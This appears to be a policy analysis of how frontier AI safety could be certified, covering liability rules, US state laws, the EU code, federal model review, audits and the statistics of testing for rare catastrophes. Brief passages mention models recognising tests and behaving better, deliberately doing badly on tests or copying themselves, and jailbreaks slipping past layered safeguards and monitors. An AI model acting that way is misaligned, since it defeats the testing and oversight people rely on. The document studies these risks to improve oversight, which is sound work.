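Compulsory insurance would deal with some of these problems earlier. Weil proposes that the required cover should grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and that developers should not be allowed to deploy a model if they can't find an insurer or enough capital of their own. The insurer would have to judge the model's safety before release, much as a certifier would. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, so its promise to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe would be worth little unless a government guaranteed it.

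The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues see promising AI developers a cap as a way to encourage strict safety practices, though they acknowledge that a cap limits only the payment, not the damage. Weil rejects the model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

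In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research into reducing AI's general risk, but not the right amount of research aimed at extreme risks, where regulation can perform better. That is a reason to check for catastrophic risks before release, whatever courts do afterwards.

### Two rules that judge a system of care

Some legal rules concern whether an organisation had an adequate system for controlling its risks, rather than whether it took a single precaution. A certifier of frontier AI would consider a similar question.

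In the US state of Delaware, shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to oversee it. The rule, which comes from the 1996 Caremark case, is very lenient towards directors. The law firm Goodwin (2019) explains that shareholders must show the directors acted in bad faith, for example by ignoring clear warnings, and not just that a reporting system failed.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) shows where that tolerance ends. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, killed three customers. According to Mondaq, the lawsuit alleged that increasingly serious food-safety problems had come to light beforehand, and there was no record that the board had ever discussed them. The directors pointed out that the company had nominally complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports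 that the court rejected this argument because compliance did not imply that the board itself monitored food safety. The court let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

By analogy, the board of a frontier AI company should probably have its own way of learning about catastrophic risks. But the rule only requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system. A sincere board with a poor system could meet that requirement, so the rule is too weak to certify safety.

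European data-protection law is stricter. In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data about more than six million people. One of those people sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone would misuse her data. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

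In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a data breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The law requires organisations to reduce the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. If every breach were a violation, there would be no point in letting an organisation show that its measures had been appropriate.

But the court also held that the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. If victims had to prove the opposite, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect. Judges must look beyond what an organisation intended and examine its measures, how it applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report in the organisation's favour can't settle the question automatically.

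This is still a process standard, but it is much harder to satisfy than the one in Schulte v. LinkedIn, because the organisation that holds the evidence has to produce it. A certifier could apply the same rule to frontier AI before release and refuse approval until the developer proved that its safeguards suited the risk. Outsiders would not have to find the flaw first, which removes one of the main objections to borrowing the courts' approach. But the certifier would have to judge how likely and how severe the harm might be. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer may be unable to prove either.

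## Do today's frontier AI rules ask for process or outcomes?

Most frontier AI rules that governments had enacted by December 2026 are process standards. Three American states require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The European Union's code of practice also commits developers to keep risk acceptable, but each developer defines "acceptable" for itself. The US federal government has held back particular models without publishing the standard it applied. None of these rules sets a figure like the one-in-ten-million yearly limit that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration.

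### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that the developer's framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights.

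The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to outcomes, but it only determines which risks a developer's framework must address. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that kept every promise in its framework and reported honestly would owe no fine under SB 53 even if its model helped someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, although the victims' families could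 still sue. Skipping a promised test could lead to a fine even if the model never hurt anyone.

A developer can put an outcome standard into its own framework. If it promised never to release a model that scored above a certain level on a weapons test, releasing one would break the law. But it can weaken the promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

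No state agency has to approve the framework or test the model. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue. The developer's own safety staff may be the state's best source of information, and the statute protects them if they report a serious danger or a violation.

The computing threshold also leaves out some important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would apparently fall outside California's statute and the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from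 2027.

### New York's lost limit on risk

New York's legislature first passed a law that limited risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

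This was the closest any of the three states came to an outcome standard. A developer with a flawless testing record would still have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene before anyone was hurt. But the act set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. A court would probably have had to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, much as Learned Hand did in negligence cases.

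Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly copies California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

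| | 2025 version | Version taking effect in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

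Hochul had a point, because a developer cannot know in advance what level of risk a court will call unreasonable. The legislature could have answered her by defining that level or telling a regulator to define it, but it removed the limit instead. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes, who had sponsored the original act, introduced a bill that would restore part of the limit. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

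The amended act is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules and charge developers for its costs.

### An outside auditor in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of the act takes effect in January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

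The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber approved (the engrossed bill), requires the developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, and the developer publishes it with redactions. A developer that fails to arrange an audit or breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

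The auditor sees the evidence without first having to show that something is wrong, a requirement that defeated the plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn. But the audit certifies only that the developer obeyed the act, which lets the developer design its own framework. An auditor who thought the developer's danger thresholds were far too high would still have to report that the developer had complied.

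### What the companies have promised

The three state laws are therefore only as demanding as the frameworks that companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

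A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored governance, and two more checked every score for consistency.

| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
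| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best framework on each criterion. If one company scored 80 and 20 per cent on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20 and 80, each would average 50 per cent, but the ceiling would be 80. The actual ceiling is 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could improve their scores a great deal by adopting promises that a competitor has already made.

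The three leading companies had different strengths. Anthropic's framework described an executive responsible for risk, a role missing from most of the others. OpenAI explained how it chose which risks to track and split loss of control into several specific risks, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly on tests. Google DeepMind covered the widest range of risks but relied on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

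All 12 frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and no company published probabilities for its risk scenarios. The frameworks therefore don't supply the outcome standard that the state laws leave out.

The study scored documents, so it can't show how carefully a company behaves. A company could earn points for setting a threshold even if the threshold was uselessly high. It could also break its promises. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. The rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, at 21 per cent, while a broader assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The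 researchers worked for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is also out of date, because the company replaced the version in the study with a new one in February 2026. The finding about vague language is probably more reliable than any single score, because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations behind all 780 scores.

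Vague language matters more now that breaking a framework can be illegal. A court can tell whether a company kept a promise to pause development when a model passes a stated test, but a promise to "consider" pausing is almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. They also found that some companies had weakened their promises without clearly explaining why. SB 53 now requires companies to explain such changes.

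### The European Union's code

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whose large-scale dangers it calls "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the Act's code of practice gives providers one way to meet these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site, the independent experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it.

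Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory to write criteria for accepting systemic risk, decide whether its model meets them, and use the answer to decide whether to proceed. Commitment 5 requires it to adopt safeguards that "ensure" the risks are acceptable. A company would therefore fail to comply if it followed every procedure but released a model whose risk exceeded the company's own limit. This makes the requirement an outcome standard, although the developer chooses the outcome it must meet.

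The code also sets a demanding standard for process. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), taking appropriate measures will often mean using "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer could use a simple test to show that a model lacks knowledge of nuclear weapons, if the result was clear enough. When the result is unclear, as it often will be for a very capable model, the developer needs better methods. The standard should also rise as research improves, without amendments to the code.

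Unlike the three states, the EU has a regulator that can examine models itself. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the EU's AI Office could now enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates these powers from 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

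These powers matter because each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The AI Office could, in principle, tell a developer that its limit is too generous. The office has had these powers for only four months, so it is hard to predict whether it will.

### Federal review without a published standard

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form". The order sets up secret tests of a model's ability in cyber operations. If a model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency can designate it a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that officials then had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could choose to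 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a passage saying that the section on this framework does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". In practice the government has gone further. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

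This resembles an outcome standard because the government seems to be judging the model instead of the developer's paperwork. The government can also block a release, whereas the three state laws rely on fines. But it has not stated what result a model must achieve, which an outcome standard requires. Developers therefore don't know what to aim for, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models returned because the company had made them safer or because officials had changed their minds.

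Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published set of cyber tests, and attackers could learn from the tests which abilities to look for. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kind of capability that would lead it to delay a release.

### Private certifiers and the race to the bottom

Some proposals would have private experts do the checking. Ball's plan would shield developers from some lawsuits if a certifier approved their standard of care. It is stronger than the state laws in one respect, because someone other than the developer would judge whether that care was good enough.

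A weaker version of the same bargain appeared in Illinois in February 2026. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements would also be enough. The developer could earn this safe harbour without a certifier judging the quality of its protocol. The laws in California, New York and Illinois offer no such protection.

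*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits of the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal ranks audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which is about the best anyone does today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives them more access to confidential information and a wider view of the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at levels 3 and 4. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

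The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves. They don't directly measure how safe the model is, so a level 4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a model was dangerous. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, which could happen within days or weeks. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date for most of the year. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and so have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about how much auditors cannot yet do.

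If developers can choose their certifier, strict certifiers may lose customers to lenient ones and lower their standards to compete, particularly if a certificate from either brings the same legal protection. Ball would guard against this by having the government oversee the certifiers, while *Regulatory Markets* proposes judging private regulators by their results.

Judging certifiers by their results would not work for catastrophic risks. Suppose lenient certification raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. A lenient certifier would still have a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99 per cent for a strict certifier. A government that waited for disasters would probably never learn which certifier was lenient, so it has to inspect the certifiers' work.

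Illinois doesn't let an auditor's fee depend on its findings, but the developer still picks the auditor and can choose a more lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies.

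Competition could also push standards up if the people who rely on certificates can recognise a good one. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to prefer strict auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and clarify what insurance must cover. Pressure from insurers should work better for ordinary accidents, which insurers can count, than for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

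### Who decides whether a framework is good enough?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and offers a rival one. ARI complains that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria" and that the state laws don't guarantee adequate frameworks.

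The blueprint distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether the developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. An Illinois auditor will certify roughly the first. ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers help with compliance but would never delegate adequacy, because it considers that a public policy decision.

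A regulator would write the minimum standards for five kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Each framework would have to state which model behaviour or test result requires the developer to act, and explain why the developer's tests were good enough. The regulator could raise the standards in each cycle but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before. In a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would stop until someone resolved it. That puts the burden on the developer, much as the European court put it on the Bulgarian tax agency.

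In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model's development or recall the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's models were unavailable for almost three weeks in June, so under this limit the government would have had to explain itself much earlier.

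ARI also has a more convincing answer to the race to the bottom. At first, government examiners would do all the checking. If a healthy market of private verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A marked disagreement between the two examinations would trigger a review, which could catch a lenient verifier before a disaster, though not if both verifiers missed the same problem.

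Under ARI's proposal, passing an examination would give a developer no protection from lawsuits. Ball's scheme offers that protection because it is voluntary and developers need a reason to join, whereas ARI's would be compulsory.

The blueprint does not say what the minimum standards would contain. A regulator could set a limit on a model's measured abilities, which would be an outcome standard, or merely require better testing, which would be a process standard. A limit would be useful only if someone could check it, and the government would need enough skilled examiners. ARI admits that the government probably could not examine every developer continuously if the number of developers grew.

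### What each instrument makes binding

The table begins with the instruments that leave the most to the developer and puts the proposals last.

| Instrument | What is binding | Required result | Who checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Nothing, unless a law applies | Mostly vague | The company | Lost reputation |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework, plus reports | None | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
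| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer's own framework, plus reports | None | State AI office, Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | The developer's own framework, reports and a yearly audit | None | Private auditor, Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | State-of-the-art methods and the developer's own risk limit | Risk the developer has justified as acceptable | EU AI Office | Orders to reduce risk, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
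| US federal practice | Government decisions about individual models | Unpublished | Federal agencies | Delayed, limited or withdrawn release |
| Proposal: Brundage and colleagues | Audits, where a buyer, insurer or government requires them | None | Private auditors | A critical report |
| Proposal: Ball | A heightened standard of care, for developers that opt in | None | Private certifiers | No protection from lawsuits |
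| Proposal: ARI | Federal minimum standards for frameworks | For the regulator to decide | Government examiners, later private verifiers | Penalties, or an emergency halt |

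## Can an outcome target for catastrophic AI risk be tested?

Developers can test an outcome target for harms that happen often, such as buggy code or minor car crashes. They can't confirm by testing that a model meets a limit as strict as Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths, although tests can show that a model breaks it. Any claim that a model meets such a limit relies mostly on arguments about what the model can do and who might misuse it.

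### Three million clean tests

Lawyers can apply the rule of three when a sample of discarded documents contains no relevant ones. The rule also works for a series of model tests with no failures, and it can be derived in a few lines.

If a model fails on a share p of its uses, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which the model would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

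To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. At one cent per test, these would cost $30,000. But a model that handles a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day at a rate of one in a million. To show that it would fail less than once a year on average, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, which would cost $11 billion.

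It is much easier to show that a model misses the target. If its true failure rate were one in a million, 1,000 tests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of turning up a failure, so a single failure would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher.

All of this concerns bad answers, which lead to catastrophe only if somebody acts on them and succeeds. A certifier would have to observe about 30 million years of use without a disaster to test Buhl and colleagues' limit directly.

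### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aerospace engineers faced this problem decades ago, because some aircraft equipment was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to about that level. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

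Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed its bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs tend to be found first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

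Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be in a program when they know only that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 95 per cent chance of lasting another 53. It would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

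By that formula, a frontier model that has gone a year without causing a catastrophe has only an even chance of going another year without one. This is surely too pessimistic, because people know other things about the model, but their confidence then comes from those other things and hardly at all from the year without a catastrophe. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test a program for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe before the test starts that it will probably last a million hours in order to believe it afterward.

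In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Real cars would eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure their death rate to within 20 per cent, which was 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

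Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the shorter distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes involving death or serious injury per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 95 per cent fewer, or about three crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check them against federally required crash reports. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who agrees that the company now drives far enough for direct comparisons with people.

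The figures don't establish the death rate, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance anyway. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' warning that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Kalra and Paddock mainly argued that companies could not prove this kind of safety before release, and Waymo's experience supports this. Waymo built its record by running a taxi service. It calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether the cars are ready. Cities could accept this because a single crash kills few people, and a bad record would have stopped the service early. Nobody would let an AI developer use deployment to measure how often its models contribute to mass-casualty attacks.

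### Why a clean record means less for AI

The rule of three assumes the tests are a fair sample of later use. Waymo's record comes from the same streets its cars will serve next month, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after its release. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. If one real request in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind that the testers never thought of, three million tests without a failure would not measure that risk.

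The tests must also be independent. A developer might produce three million prompts by rewording 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt, the developer has effectively run only 3,000 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

Independence matters for safeguards too. Butler and Finelli considered a system in which three separately written programs vote on every answer. If each is wrong once in a million times and their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to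 fail on it too.

An AI developer might combine a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its answers and a monitor that watches for suspicious users. If each misses one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, only one attack in a billion gets past all three. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter for the same reason. Experiments can reveal that safeguards fail together, but Butler and Finelli's argument implies that no feasible experiment can confirm that their failures are independent at rates this low.

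Another assumption is that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to be confident in the fix seems to be another long run without failures. Developers also update frontier models often. Results from the old version count towards the new one only if the two behave alike, which the developer has to show.

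The biggest difference may be that people deliberately try to make AI models fail, whereas bad weather isn't aimed at an autopilot's bugs. If one in a trillion possible prompts breaks a model's safeguards, three million random tests will almost certainly miss them all, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly and post it online. The failure rate then depends on how hard attackers look, which no sample of ordinary prompts can measure.

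More computing power only increases the number of tests that can be run. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had moved to whether the test set-up and the check on the answers could be trusted. For a frontier model, a person or an automated grader has to judge whether any of the three million answers was dangerous, and a grader that can't recognise an unfamiliar way of making a poison will pass it every time.

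### Testing what a model can do

Because developers can't count catastrophes, they measure things that a catastrophe would require. One approach is what Stelling and colleagues describe as an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Suppose every route to a certain weapon requires someone to work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. A developer gives its model 400 questions on this, each with four possible answers, and the model gets 25 per cent right, the score expected from guessing. The margin of error is only about 4 percentage points.

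A few hundred questions are enough here because the test measures a general ability rather than a rare lapse. If the model can't do something, it doesn't matter how many times a day people ask it to. The inability argument is therefore the best substitute for an outcome test when it is available.

The argument that a model can't do something dangerous works only if the test drew out the best the model could do. Developers can search for prompts that produce a dangerous behaviour or retrain the model to show it, but they can miss it by searching in the wrong place. The argument also stops working as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since then.

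A model that knows a lot about a weapon may still add little to what a search engine provides. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give both groups internet access but only one group the model, and compare how well they do on a harmless or written version of the dangerous task. OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by less than one point out of ten for both experts and students, which could have been due to chance. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the result is now useful mainly as an example of the method.

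Even a fairly large trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose ten of 100 novices succeed at a laboratory task with a model, and five of 100 succeed without it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to 5.6, so the model could have hindered them slightly or helped a great deal. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling from 5 to 10 per cent. If nobody in a group of 100 succeeds, then by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

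The volunteers also differ from the people a regulator worries about. A terrorist group may have years to work and members who already know some biology, while a trial usually gives ordinary people a limited time. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the researchers have recruited hundreds of people and finished the laboratory work.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

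An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt produces one. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer about once in 10,000 attempts would probably look safe in an ordinary test, but repeated sampling can reveal that rate.

They then use the worst prompts in a small sample to predict the worst prompt in a much larger one. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by a constant factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Assuming it keeps shrinking by a third, a developer could predict, without having seen a dangerous answer, that the worst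 of 10,000 prompts will work about one time in 460 and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. But across all their sample sizes and models, the typical error was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

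Most of these experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence, which takes less computation than checking for any useful answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

They also found that when many prompts each have a small chance of working, the chance that at least one works can be high. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. A developer that looked only for a reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) would miss this risk.

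The method improves on counting failures, but it keeps some of the assumptions that make the rule of three unreliable. The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and no attacker changed tactics after a refusal. The forecasts also had no uncertainty ranges. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, whereas going from three million tests to a year of use at a billion requests a day requires a factor of about 120,000. They expect the trend to hold at larger scales. Butler and Finelli's work gives some reason to doubt this, because a statistical model can be accurate for moderately rare failures but wrong for extremely rare ones, where nobody can check it. Most of the team worked for Anthropic, whose models they tested, though they are open about these limits.

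### Putting a number on the whole chain

Even with a perfect forecast of dangerous answers, an analyst would need a quantitative risk model to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Such a model splits the path to the harm into steps and estimates each one. Some estimates can come from capability tests or uplift trials, but the analyst usually has to ask experts for others, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

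Suppose experts think that ten groups a year seriously attempt a mass-casualty attack, that 10 per cent of them would rely on a certain model, and that the model would raise each such group's chance of success by one in 1,000. The model then adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001 expected attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years. That is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example.

But each of those three estimates could easily be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be anywhere from about one attack in 19 years to one in 54,000 years. If the experts erred in the same direction on all three, the true figure could be as high as one attack a year or as low as one in a million years, and even the lowest rate is ten times the limit.

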